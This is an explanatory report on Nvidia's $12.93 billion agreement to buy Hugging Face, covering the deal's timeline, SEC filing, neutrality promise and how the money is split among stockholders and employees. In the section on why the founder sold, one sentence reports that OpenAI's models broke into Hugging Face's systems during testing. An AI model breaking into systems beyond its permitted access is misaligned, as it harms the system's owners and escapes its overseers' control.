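# Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face: terms and valuation

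## What is Hugging Face, and how did Nvidia come to buy it?

Hugging Face is a New York company that runs the main website for sharing open AI models. On September 2, 2026, Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, signed an agreement to buy it for a headline price of $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion of that is for Hugging Face's stockholders, and up to about $1.0 billion is Nvidia equity for employees who join Nvidia. As of early December 2026, the deal had not closed.

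### The two companies

Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs. Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, describes them as chips originally used to draw video game graphics at high speed. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, which is what training and running an AI model requires. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) puts Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue at $96.2 billion and its net income at $59.7 billion. At that rate, Nvidia's net income would equal the $12.93 billion price in a little under three weeks.

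Much of this money comes from a few buyers. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, estimated in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) that seven companies account for about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and some of them, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, are developing their own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says cloud providers make up only half of the business and open models largely drive the other half. Both accounts can be true, since Ellerbroek's seven include AI developers as well as cloud providers.

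Open models matter to a chipmaker because whoever downloads one has to find hardware to run it on. That hardware is usually Nvidia's, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. A company that uses a closed model, such as those of OpenAI or Anthropic, instead sends its requests to the developer and never holds the model.

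Most of those downloads happen on Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, all French, started the company in 2016 to build a chatbot for teenagers, which Contrary Research calls an "AI best friend", and named it after the hugging face emoji. The company changed direction in late 2018, when Google released a language model called BERT. Within a week, its team had published a free version of BERT for PyTorch, a widely used AI programming toolkit. According to *Nvidia reportedly acquires AI project hosting platform Hugging Face for $12.9B* (Deutscher, 2026), the company launched its main product, the Hub, in 2020.

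The Hub works much like GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. A developer uploads a model's parameters and a description. Other people search for the model, download it, adjust it with their own data and often upload the result as a new model. The site also holds datasets for training and testing, and small applications that let visitors try a model in a web browser.

Hugging Face has over 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 200,000 companies use it, according to Nvidia's announcement of the deal, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Hugging Face reported 13 million users and about 2 million public models for 2025, so it is growing fast. Nvidia has more than 500 models and 250 datasets on the site, which Huang says makes it the largest contributor.

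### How a free platform earns money

Users can share and download public models on the Hub for free. Hugging Face earns revenue from paid subscription tiers, enterprise hosting and computing, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI model hub Hugging Face exploring sale at $13B valuation* (2026).

Companies that buy Hugging Face's subscriptions and enterprise hosting are paying for privacy and control. Their engineers can work together on unreleased models in private repositories, with security controls that the free version lacks. Nvidia itself bought this product, and Delangue, posting on the site as clem, welcomed it as an enterprise customer with almost 2,000 staff on the platform.

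Hugging Face sells computing power to people who need machines to run the models they find on the Hub. Its Inference Endpoints service provides the machines and adds capacity automatically as requests increase. For training, Hugging Face's *Introducing Training Cluster as a Service* presents a joint offering with Nvidia that gives researchers access to large groups of GPUs. The company also sells storage, which some customers use in place of Amazon's, and, more recently, robots. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, reports that a robotic duck brought in more than $5 million in its first five days on sale, but that the cloud services are the main source of revenue.

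All this added up to roughly $150 million in annualized revenue in 2026, according to press reports; Hugging Face has never published a figure. Even if all of it came from the 200,000 companies on the platform, they would be paying an average of $750 a year each, so most of them probably pay little or nothing. Huang called them "enterprise customers" on television, but in his written announcement he said only that they use the platform.

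The free part is expensive to run. A SiliconANGLE analysis of the deal said that running the world's registry of models on so little revenue was a structural problem, because storage, bandwidth and security scanning all cost money and the number of open models keeps rising. Free users add to those costs immediately but bring in revenue only later, if ever.

### From the first approach to the announcement

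Nvidia joined other investors in Hugging Face's 2023 funding round. In 2025, according to press reports, Hugging Face declined a further Nvidia investment that would have valued it at $7 billion.

Delangue and Huang described how the sale began in a joint television interview, transcribed in CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026). Delangue said that during the summer of 2026 he concluded that Hugging Face and open-source AI in general were at a turning point and needed more resources, and he went to see Huang. Neither man gave a date for the meeting, but it came after Huang had led an open letter supporting open-weight models, which Delangue also signed, and only "a few weeks" before the announcement.

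The first public news of a possible sale came on Sunday, August 23, when Business Insider reported that Hugging Face was working with a bank to gauge bidders' interest at a valuation of $13 billion or more, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The report named no bidder, but Salesforce, the business software company, emerged as one within days. Deutscher wrote on August 27 that Nvidia was believed to have entered the contest after Salesforce showed interest, and a week later that Salesforce had reportedly tried to buy Hugging Face first. Salesforce had already invested in Hugging Face through its investment arm, Salesforce Ventures, which led the 2023 funding round.

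Salesforce's reported bid seems slightly at odds with Delangue's statement that he went to Huang first, but they can both be true if Salesforce made an unsolicited approach and Delangue then turned to Nvidia before looking for anyone else. Huang confirmed that there was competition. He told CNBC that his first thought was that he would have preferred Hugging Face to stay independent, but there were other bidders, and $12.9 billion "is what it took to close the deal". Asked who they were, he said it "only matters who wins". We therefore have Huang's word that there were rival bidders, but the evidence that Salesforce was one of them comes from press reports. Huang has some reason to mention rivals, since Nvidia has just paid 86 times revenue, but Hugging Face's use of a bank also suggests that there were other bidders.

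On the evening of August 26, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the agreement. Business Insider reported more cautiously that the companies had held serious talks at a price above $13 billion but had signed nothing, and that the deal could still fail. The Next Web's *Nvidia is reportedly in talks to buy Hugging Face for $12.9bn* described both accounts and noted that neither company had confirmed either.

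Both reports turned out to be largely right. The Information correctly identified the buyer and the price, and Business Insider was right that the companies had not yet signed a contract. Two companies can agree on a price before their lawyers finish the contract, and either can usually walk away until they sign a definitive agreement, the binding contract for an acquisition. Nvidia and Hugging Face signed theirs on September 2, a week after The Information's report, according to Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

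Huang published the announcement the next morning, Thursday, September 3, shortly before 8 a.m. in New York. He and Delangue then appeared together on CNBC, a few minutes after Huang joined an all-staff meeting at Hugging Face, and the companies held a call with reporters later that day. The three founders and their team are to move to Nvidia and keep the Hugging Face brand. Delangue said they would still run an independent, neutral platform inside Nvidia, and Huang wrote that developers would not have to use Nvidia's chips.

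### Why Delangue sold

Delangue most often cited scale as the reason. The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026) quotes him saying that the platform "needs more compute, more support, more collaboration, and more visibility". He told reporters that his target was 100 million people building AI on Hugging Face within the next few years, compared with 18 million now, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (2026). Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* adds that he wanted to be able to plan for the next ten years.

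Hugging Face does not appear to have been running out of money. In November 2025 Delangue said that about half of the roughly $400 million it had raised was still unspent, and in 2026 he described the company as close to profitable. It could have carried on at its existing size. But the argument about resources has some force if the company was to grow more than fivefold while most users paid nothing.

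But it is an argument for raising money, and Hugging Face had turned down $500 million from Nvidia only the year before, reportedly because the founders did not want one investor to have so much influence over a neutral platform. Selling Nvidia the whole company gives it far more influence, so something else must have changed. Delangue discusses that change in his other remarks.

One of them concerns the AI industry as a whole. Delangue told CNBC that he saw two paths. Either a few companies with closed models dominate and everybody else rents AI from them, or open models let people own what they build. He thought it had become necessary to "double down" on the second. On the press call he argued that Nvidia's support for open models would spread power in AI more widely. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and Delangue said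 the episode had shown him how important open models are for defense.

His view of Nvidia also changed. He told reporters that Hugging Face had refused many offers over the years, but that this summer "the planets aligned" and its team grew more and more convinced that Nvidia was the right owner. He told CNBC that Huang's open letter was another sign that the two companies shared a mission. He would not confirm the earlier $500 million offer and warned that press reports about Hugging Face's fundraising could be far from reality.

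Delangue did not give the price as a reason for the sale, but it probably mattered, since a bank was involved and there was more than one bidder. He had said earlier that Hugging Face put long-term sustainability ahead of short-term profits or raising as much money as possible. Before the announcement, The Next Web remarked that a sale to Nvidia would be close to a complete reversal of that position. Delangue would presumably answer that Nvidia's money makes the platform sustainable. Whether he is right depends on how Nvidia runs it after closing, when ownership passes and the stockholders are paid.

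### Price, valuation and revenue: a worked example

Reports on the deal compare the price with Hugging Face's revenue and with what investors valued it at in 2023. An invented company helps explain these comparisons.

Tern sells scheduling software to dentists. It took in $8 million over the past twelve months, but it is growing, and last month it brought in $1 million. Multiplying that month by twelve gives an annualized revenue of $12 million, which reflects Tern's current pace, though it has never earned that much in a year. The figure is a fair guide to the coming year if the dentists pay by subscription and stay, but not if last month included a large one-off sale.

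Two years ago, investors put $5 million into Tern and received a tenth of its shares. If a tenth is worth $5 million, the whole company is worth $50 million. This is called Tern's post-money valuation because it includes the $5 million the investors put in. Without that money, Tern was worth $45 million. Nobody offered to buy the other nine tenths at the same price per share, so the $50 million is inferred from a small purchase.

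Now a buyer offers $240 million for all of Tern. This is an actual price for the whole company, because the buyer will pay for every share. It is 4.8 times the old post-money valuation. If Tern has issued no new shares since then, the investors get $24 million for their $5 million.

A revenue multiple is the price divided by a year's revenue:

- on annualized revenue, $240 million ÷ $12 million = 20
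- on the revenue of the past twelve months, $240 million ÷ $8 million = 30

Suppose also that the buyer has set aside $24 million of the $240 million for employees who stay. Tern's owners then receive $216 million, and the multiples fall to 18 and 27. The same deal now has four correct multiples, so a multiple means little unless you know which price and which revenue were used to calculate it.

A high multiple also doesn't prove that the buyer has overpaid. If Tern's revenue doubles from its current pace to $24 million a year, the buyer will have paid ten times that. Or the buyer may expect gains that won't appear in Tern's revenue. For example, a maker of dental X-ray machines might want Tern because dentists who use its software could start buying the machines.

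The relevant comparison is Hugging Face's post-money valuation of $4.5 billion in 2023, when investors put in $235 million. Most reports use the revenue multiple of about 86 that Estrada (2026) gave the day after the announcement, which is $12.93 billion divided by roughly $150 million of annualized revenue.

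## What did Nvidia disclose in its 8-K, and what did it leave out?

Nvidia disclosed some of the terms in an 8-K, the report US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about major events between quarterly reports. Huang's announcement had given only the total, $12,930,300,000. The 8-K split this into a purchase price of about $11.9 billion and a retention program of up to about $1.0 billion. It also gave the expected closing period, the closing conditions, a promise about how Nvidia would run the platform, and new risk warnings. Most of the other terms companies negotiate in an acquisition remain private.

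### Signed on September 2, filed on September 3

Nvidia filed the 8-K at 8:03 a.m. Eastern on September 3, the morning after the companies signed the agreement, according to *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B* (2026), a page on secwatch.observer, an automated tracker of such filings. The filing came about four minutes after Huang's announcement and almost an hour and a half before the stock market opened.

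Many accounts merge the two dates, probably because the cover of an 8-K carries the date of the earliest event it reports. This one is dated September 2, although the SEC received it on September 3. The filing database Equibles lists both dates correctly in *NVDA · Nvidia Corp · Documents*. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* describes Nvidia as "finalizing" the agreement on September 2, which is true of the contract, but the purchase had not closed.

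### The price and the closing date

The $11.9 billion is approximate and subject to adjustments, which Nvidia has not described. Buyers of private companies usually adjust the price at closing for the seller's cash, debts and unpaid deal costs. The effect is probably small here. If Nvidia pays extra for the funding that Hugging Face hasn't spent, the price would rise by perhaps $200 million, or less than 2%.

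So the exact figure in Huang's announcement can't be a precise forecast of what Nvidia will pay, since it adds an approximate price to a maximum. It looks like a joke. In Unicode, the standard that computers use to encode text, the hugging face emoji is number 129303 in decimal, and adding five zeros gives the headline price. Presumably the companies agreed on roughly $12.9 billion and then picked the digits to match the emoji.

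Press accounts describe the purchase price as cash. secwatch.observer does too, but a language model wrote its summary of the filing, and the site tells readers to check the original before relying on it. The Energy Mag gives the same amount but no form of payment, and Huang's announcement doesn't mention one either. Cash is still by far the most likely form of payment. NVIDIA (2026) reported $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities for the quarter ended July 26, and $39.0 billion in share buybacks over six months. Nvidia has little reason to issue new shares for an acquisition it can easily afford when it is spending that much to reduce its share count.

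The retention program, by contrast, consists of Nvidia equity. The total could be less than the filing's "up to" amount because some employees may not join Nvidia or may leave early. Under accounting rules, Nvidia will record what it pays for Hugging Face's shares as the cost of the acquisition, but it will record the equity employees earn by staying as a pay expense over the years they work for it. On July 26, Nvidia already had $19.4 billion of such expense still to record for awards to its existing staff, so the program would add about 5%.

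Nvidia expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027, four to ten months after signing. *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision* (Estrada, 2026) cites the filing for the same period. This must mean calendar 2027, because Nvidia's fiscal 2027 began in January 2026 and its first half ended before the companies signed. Unless the deal closes in January, Hugging Face will first appear in Nvidia's accounts in fiscal 2028.

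Closing depends on regulatory approvals, including antitrust clearance, and on customary conditions. Customary conditions usually require that no court has forbidden the deal, that the seller's statements about its business are still accurate, that both sides have kept their pre-closing promises, and that nothing has seriously damaged the seller in the meantime. Often the seller's stockholders must also approve, and sometimes a minimum number of key employees must agree to stay. Outsiders can infer from the word "customary" that Nvidia considers the conditions ordinary, but not which ones are in the contract.

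### Why Nvidia filed it under "other events"

An 8-K has numbered items for different kinds of news, and the item determines how much a company has to disclose. Nvidia used Item 8.01, "Other Events", and Item 9.01, "Financial Statements and Exhibits". Readers might have expected it to use Item 1.01, "Entry into a Material Definitive Agreement".

A company must report under Item 1.01 when it signs a contract outside its ordinary business that is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The report is due within four business days, which in this case would have been by September 9 because of Labor Day. It must give the date and the parties, and briefly describe the material terms. For a merger, the company normally also has to make the agreement public.

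Item 8.01 is voluntary, with no required contents and generally no deadline. A company can use it to disclose anything that it thinks its stockholders would want to know and that no other item covers. But the company takes on more legal liability for what it files under Item 8.01 than under Item 7.01, which many companies use for press releases and investor presentations.

The choice suggests that Nvidia did not consider the agreement material to a company of its size. The purchase price is 3.7% of the $320.3 billion in total assets that Nvidia reported a week before signing. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ended October 25, so it takes in Hugging Face's estimated annual revenue about every three hours. Morningstar's analyst note *Nvidia* also calls the deal financially immaterial to Nvidia's future results, but argues that it strengthens Nvidia's position among developers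 of open models.

Nvidia's earlier attempt to buy Arm, the British chip designer, offers a comparison. The $40 billion price agreed in September 2020 was larger than all of Nvidia's assets at the time, and Nvidia filed under Item 1.01 and attached the agreement. It has used that item more recently too. agent402.tools' *NVIDIA CORP due diligence* (2026) counts one Item 1.01 report in the twelve months to November 21, 2026. It also counts one report of a new financial obligation, so the contract behind the Item 1.01 report may have been a loan.

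There is also a case that the deal is material. Nvidia spent only $298 million on acquisitions in the six months to July 26, and the purchase price of Hugging Face is about 40 times that. The SEC sets no percentage above which a contract becomes material, and a contract can be important to investors because of its effect on a company's strategy. Huang evidently thought the deal was important enough for a personal announcement and a television interview. Still, the deal is unlikely to change Nvidia's 2027 profits much, and on that basis reporting it under Item 8.01 is defensible.

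The deal's small size relative to Nvidia will also limit what Nvidia has to disclose later. A company must file another 8-K when it completes an acquisition that costs more than 10% of its total assets, which for Nvidia would be about $32 billion. It generally has to publish the acquired company's audited accounts only if the acquisition meets a 20% significance test. Hugging Face is far below both thresholds. Nvidia can announce the closing voluntarily, but it will probably never have to publish Hugging Face's revenue.

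### The promise to keep the platform open

Nvidia committed in the 8-K to keeping Hugging Face's platform open, including support for other chip makers, according to secwatch.observer. The Energy Mag adds that developers and researchers will still be able to share and access models and datasets freely. Huang gave the fullest version in the announcement, promising that users would choose their own models, software frameworks, clouds and chips, and that Hugging Face would support open models "from every model builder".

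StorageReview's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.93B* calls neutrality the central issue for existing users. Huang wrote that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to build on the platform or deploy models through it. Nvidia could keep this promise and still favor its own chips. It could make them the default when a user clicks to run a model, rank models that it has optimized higher in search results, or release features for its own chips months before releasing them for AMD's.

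Axios raised this doubt about steering and also asked what usage data Nvidia will get. Hugging Face's records of which models people download, and which they then run on its servers, would be valuable to Nvidia because it has to design chips years ahead. The announcement sets no limit on how Nvidia may use these records. It also makes no promise about prices, so "freely" in The Energy Mag's account may mean without restrictions rather than without charge.

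Huang wrote that the platform "will remain" open and "will continue" to support other hardware, but he gave no minimum number of years. Nvidia announced in November that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is running the company while the board looks for a successor, according to Equibles. Huang's resignation doesn't cancel the promise, because Nvidia made it as a company, but the next chief executive may care less about it.

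Suppose that in 2029 Nvidia decides to drop support for rival chips. It is hard to find anyone who could make it stop:

- Hugging Face's users probably couldn't, because a general statement of intent in an announcement is not normally a contract with the people who read it.
- Hugging Face's present stockholders could have negotiated a binding clause in the merger agreement. If they did, Nvidia hasn't disclosed it, and once they have their money they would have little reason to go to court over it.
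- Nvidia's stockholders could sue over a false statement in an SEC filing, but they would generally have to show that Nvidia didn't mean what it wrote in 2026 and that they lost money as a result. A sincere plan that managers later abandon is much harder to attack.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise can qualify. A company that announces a change of policy in advance is in a stronger position than one that breaks its promise quietly.

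Nvidia's promise is closer to a statement of policy than to an obligation, but regulators reviewing the deal could make it enforceable by making it a condition of approval, with a set duration and a monitor. When Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020, China's competition regulator required it to keep the two companies' products working with those of competitors. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions.

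Commercial pressure may restrain Nvidia more than the law does. Morningstar points out that model builders might leave if Nvidia tilted the platform in its own favor. A model is a set of files that its developer can upload elsewhere in an afternoon, but the 18 million users would have to follow, and much software downloads models from Hugging Face by default. An obvious move against AMD or Google would probably cause an exodus, but a small change that the promise doesn't cover, such as a slightly better button for Nvidia's chips, probably wouldn't.

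### New warnings about open and Chinese models

Nvidia also added to its risk factors in the 8-K, the warnings a listed company gives about what could hurt its business. It warned that governments could restrict open models, which could affect Hugging Face's platform. In The Energy Mag's more detailed account, some groups are lobbying for stricter controls, many important open models come from China, and new limits on distributing or using them could materially affect both Hugging Face and Nvidia.

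Risk factors normally appear in annual and quarterly reports. Nvidia had filed a quarterly report on August 26, a week before signing, and the next one was months away. Adding the warning to the 8-K let Nvidia disclose the risk without waiting for that report. It also gives Nvidia some legal protection, because investors who lose money have a weaker claim if the company had described the risk. Companies therefore list many risks that never materialize, so the warning doesn't mean Nvidia expects the problem to occur.

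This one does describe a live dispute, though. In July 2026, Huang told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese open models (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). Axios described this as a challenge to Trump administration officials and to US AI developers lobbying Washington to shut the models out, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both Nvidia customers. The open letter that Huang and Delangue signed was part of the same dispute. Its signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports. The letter appeared four days after news that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, but it didn't mention China.

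Nvidia had acknowledged part of the risk before it signed the deal. OECD's *Nvidia Expands Support for Chinese AI Models Amid U.S. Regulatory Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes Nvidia's work to make models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen run well on its products, and its warning that US rules could restrict this work. Buying Hugging Face would expose Nvidia in a second way, because it would distribute Chinese models itself as well as help customers run them.

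Nvidia apparently considered the agreement immaterial, but its filing about the deal warned of material harm from restrictions on open models. That harm wouldn't be limited to Hugging Face. If American companies could no longer use Chinese open models, some would switch to closed models and stop buying or renting their own hardware. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $47.5 billion of quarterly data center revenue from AI clouds, industry and enterprises, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. If Huang is even half right that open models largely drive Nvidia's business outside the big cloud providers, a ban could cost Nvidia more in one quarter than the price of Hugging Face.

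A ban on distributing Chinese models would also conflict with the promise of openness, because Nvidia would have to obey it and could no longer host models from every builder. Hugging Face would have had to obey it as an independent American company too, but Nvidia has far more other business with the US government to protect, so it might be quicker to remove models when the rules are unclear.

### The terms that remain private

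Nvidia does not appear to have published the merger agreement. Accounts of the 8-K don't mention an attached copy, and the report on Nvidia's November results, as summarized by secwatch.observer, only lists the deal among the quarter's news. Nvidia may have attached the agreement to its full quarterly report for the period ended October 25, which includes the signing date, but it would have had to do so only if it considered the agreement material. The SEC's deadline for that report was December 4, and agent402.tools did not include it in its list of Nvidia's filings through November 21.

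Besides the details of the price adjustments, these are the main terms that Nvidia has not disclosed, with what each normally does:

- A termination fee is money that one side owes the other if the deal fails for certain reasons. A buyer often agrees to pay one if regulators block the purchase.
- An escrow is part of the price that a third party holds for a year or more after closing, so that the buyer can recover money if the seller's statements about its business turn out to be false.
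- The outside date is the deadline after which either side can usually walk away if the deal hasn't closed. It often moves back automatically if regulators need more time.
- A vesting schedule sets how long employees must stay before the equity they receive is fully theirs.
- An efforts clause sets how far the buyer must go to win approval, for example whether it has to accept a regulator's conditions or fight a lawsuit.

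The termination fee and the outside date matter most while the deal is pending. If regulators are still reviewing it in July 2027, outsiders won't know whether Hugging Face is free to leave or whether Nvidia would owe it anything. The published terms of the Arm deal, by contrast, showed that Arm's owner, SoftBank, would keep a $1.25 billion advance payment, and it did so when the deal collapsed in 2022. A fee of 5% of the purchase price, a plausible figure, would be trivial for Nvidia, but at about $600 million it would equal four years of Hugging Face's current revenue. Without a fee, Hugging Face could spend most of a year waiting for an owner and get nothing for the disruption.

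Vesting becomes more important after closing. The three founders are probably best placed to object if Nvidia starts to favor its own chips. Employees whose equity vests over four years have a reason to stay until 2031, but if most of it vests after one year, they could leave in 2028 without giving up much.

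## Who receives the $12.93 billion?

About 92% of the $12.93 billion is the purchase price for Hugging Face's stockholders, and the rest is for the retention program. PYMNTS's *Nvidia to Buy Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion in Open-AI Push* (2026), drawing on Reuters, describes the purchase price as going to investors. Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* uses "shareholders", which is more accurate because founders and employees normally also own a large part of a startup.

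### Founders, employees and early backers

Hugging Face is private and doesn't have to publish a list of its stockholders, so any figure for a particular holder is an estimate. At the purchase price, each 1% of the company is worth about $119 million.

The three founders probably gain the most as individuals. Founders of a startup that has been through several funding rounds often own 10% to 30% of it between them, which here would be $1.2 billion to $3.6 billion. Their share may well be in the upper half of that range, because Hugging Face sold little equity to raise its money. Contrary Research's *Hugging Face* puts its total funding at $395.2 million, and $235 million of that came from the 2023 round, in which investors received only about 5% of the company.

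The $500 million investment that Hugging Face turned down in 2025 would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini cites. At a valuation of $7 billion, it would have bought about 7% of the company, on top of the small stake Nvidia already had. So no other outside investor can own much more than 8%, which is worth roughly $1 billion at the purchase price. If "minority shareholder" includes the founders, as it strictly should when nobody holds a majority, the same limit applies to each of them, and together they would get at most about $3 billion. These estimates depend on the Financial Times report, which Delangue has declined to confirm.

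Startup employees mostly hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed when the company grants them. In a sale, the holder of a vested option usually receives the difference between that price and the deal price. Someone with vested options to buy $1 million worth of shares for $150,000 would get $850,000 before tax. Startups commonly set aside 10% to 20% of their shares for staff, so Hugging Face's current and former employees might receive $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion this way, which is more than the whole retention program.

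The earliest backers make the highest returns. TradingView's *NVDA* names the basketball player Kevin Durant as an unlikely winner, though the size of his stake isn't public. In a hypothetical case, an investor who puts $100,000 into a startup worth $10 million owns 1% of it. If later funding rounds cut that to 0.5%, the stake would be worth about $60 million at Hugging Face's purchase price, or 600 times the original investment.

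The people who made the models on the platform get nothing unless they own shares. Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, told Forlini it was unfortunate that Hugging Face "never found a way for us to monetize our creations". The price is about $4,000 for each of the 3 million models on the site, though a few popular models probably account for most of the value. Hartford has a point, since there would be little to buy without the uploads. But the uploaders got free hosting and a large audience in return, and they chose to let anyone download their work for free.

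### What Nvidia's rivals get

Some of the money will go to Nvidia's top competitors, as Deutscher points out, because AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in the 2023 round. So did Salesforce and, according to PYMNTS, Amazon, which designs its own AI chips.

The amounts are small, though. The investors in that round together bought about 5.2% of Hugging Face ($235 million ÷ $4.5 billion), and 5.2% of the purchase price is around $620 million. If Salesforce put in $85 million as the lead investor, and AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Amazon and Nvidia put in $30 million each, each of those five stakes would now be worth about $79 million. The round had other investors too, and Hugging Face may have issued new shares since, so the real figures are probably lower, unless one of the chipmakers also bought shares at another time.

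Several competing chipmakers own part of Hugging Face, and they may care more about losing their stakes than about the money they receive. Their ownership supports Hugging Face's claim to be neutral and probably gives them some access to its management. Once the deal closes, Nvidia will own the whole company. The rivals probably can't prevent this by refusing to sell, because startup investors normally sign agreements that oblige them to join a sale once enough other holders approve it.

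### How preferred and common stock share the money

Startup investors usually buy preferred stock, while founders and employees hold common stock. The main difference in a sale is the liquidation preference, which entitles preferred stockholders to get their original investment back before common stockholders receive anything. In the standard version, preferred stockholders can instead convert their shares into common stock and receive a percentage of the price.

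Assuming Hugging Face's 2023 investors have standard terms, their choice would look like this at different sale prices:

| Hugging Face sells for | Money back | 5.2% of the price | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0 billion | $235 million | $52 million | Take the money back |
| $4.5 billion | $235 million | $235 million | No difference |
| $11.9 billion | $235 million | $621 million | Convert to common stock |

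At $11.9 billion, every investor does better by converting to common stock, so the liquidation preferences don't apply and all stockholders receive the same amount per share. In a sale at $1.0 billion, by contrast, the 2023 investors would receive almost a quarter of the money despite owning a twentieth of the company, leaving less for everyone else. In a sale at $300 million, the preferences would exceed the price, and founders and employees might get nothing.

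Hugging Face hasn't published its investors' terms, and some investors negotiate better ones. Those with "participating" preferred stock get their money back and then share in the rest. Even if every investor had this right, they would receive $395 million before the rest was divided, or 3.3% of the purchase price. An employee expecting $1 million for common stock would get about $967,000. Some investors negotiate a guarantee of several times their money, but the 2023 investors would need a guarantee of more than 2.6 times to get more than they would by converting to common stock. Hugging Face was so sought-after in 2023 that it had little reason to agree to that.

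### Nvidia's existing stake

Nvidia has been a minority stockholder since the 2023 round, and the deal turns that stake into full ownership, as Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* notes. A merger agreement usually cancels the shares the buyer already owns, and the other holders receive cash for theirs. Nvidia hasn't disclosed whether the $11.9 billion counts its own shares, but if they are worth about $79 million, they would make up less than 1% of that figure.

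Nvidia's existing stake does affect its accounts. Under Topic 805, the US accounting standard for acquisitions, a company that gains control of a business it already partly owns must revalue its existing stake at fair value on the closing date, as if it had sold that stake and then bought the whole company. Any increase is added to that quarter's profit, although no cash comes in.

If Nvidia paid $30 million for its stake in 2023 and the stake is worth $79 million at closing, it would record a gain of $49 million. The gain would be smaller if Nvidia has already raised the stake's value in its books. US rules require this when a company uses the common cost-based method for private holdings and sees similar shares sell at a higher price. Even the full $49 million would be less than 0.1% of the $65.3 billion in net income Nvidia reported for the quarter ended October 25.

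### Why Nvidia pays employees separately

A high purchase price makes it harder for the buyer to keep staff, because many of the people who built the company become wealthy on closing day and lose their main financial reason to stay. Raising the price would make this worse, since most of the extra money would go to investors and former employees, and current staff would get their part whether or not they stayed. A retention program pays only the people the buyer wants to keep, and only if they stay.

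The retention award also helps recent hires. An engineer who joined in 2019 may have options worth millions, while one who joined in spring 2026 may have unvested options with a high exercise price. The award could be most of what the newer engineer gets from the deal.

Investors would rather have all the money in the purchase price. If Nvidia had paid the full $12.93 billion to stockholders, each 1% of Hugging Face would have been worth about $10 million more. The founders have an interest in both parts, since they own shares and will also become Nvidia employees. Startup acquisitions often involve bargaining over this split, but how Nvidia and Hugging Face settled on roughly 92% for stockholders and 8% for employees isn't public.

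Nvidia hasn't published the vesting schedule either. Large technology companies usually grant restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares on set dates if the employee still works there. On a typical four-year schedule, an employee with a $2.4 million award might receive $600,000 worth of shares after the first year and $150,000 worth every quarter after that. Someone who resigned after 18 months would keep $900,000 and lose $1.5 million.

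Those amounts assume that Nvidia's share price stays the same. Companies usually convert the dollar value into a fixed number of shares at the start, so if the share price doubles, the award's value doubles too, and if it halves, employees may find better offers elsewhere. The $1.0 billion is therefore presumably the value at the time of the grant, and employees may eventually receive more or less.

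The $12.93 billion price counts the retention program at its maximum. If employees fail to earn a fifth of the program's equity and Nvidia doesn't grant it to anyone else, the total falls to about $12.7 billion. The German broadcaster DW reports that the whole company is due to join Nvidia, so take-up should be high at first, but it is less certain how many employees will stay after a year or two.

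### The average award

The highest published headcount for Hugging Face is more than double the lowest. The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models*, an August 2026 article that draws on an interview with Wolf, gives the lowest figure, 250. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Hugging Face have?* estimates 393 as of June 2026, and Contrary Research listed 655 in January.

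Dividing $1.0 billion by each of these gives the average award, if Nvidia grants the full amount, everyone on the payroll joins and stays for four years, and nobody new shares in the program:

| Source | Employees | Average award | Per year over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | 250 | $4.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Revelio Labs | 393 | $2.5 million | $640,000 |
| Contrary Research | 655 | $1.5 million | $380,000 |

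The true headcount is probably between 250 and 400. The Next Web's figure is recent and comes from an article whose author spoke to a founder, though it may be a round number. Outside estimates like the one from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, tend to be too high for a company like Hugging Face, because volunteers who contribute to its open-source projects sometimes list it as their employer. Contrary Research's number is the oldest, and it is consistent with either of the others only if Hugging Face lost at least 40% of its staff within months. An average award of $2.5 million to $4 million is therefore a reasonable estimate.

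New hires before closing shouldn't change this much. Revelio Labs counted 19 job postings in 2026, 45% fewer than in 2025.

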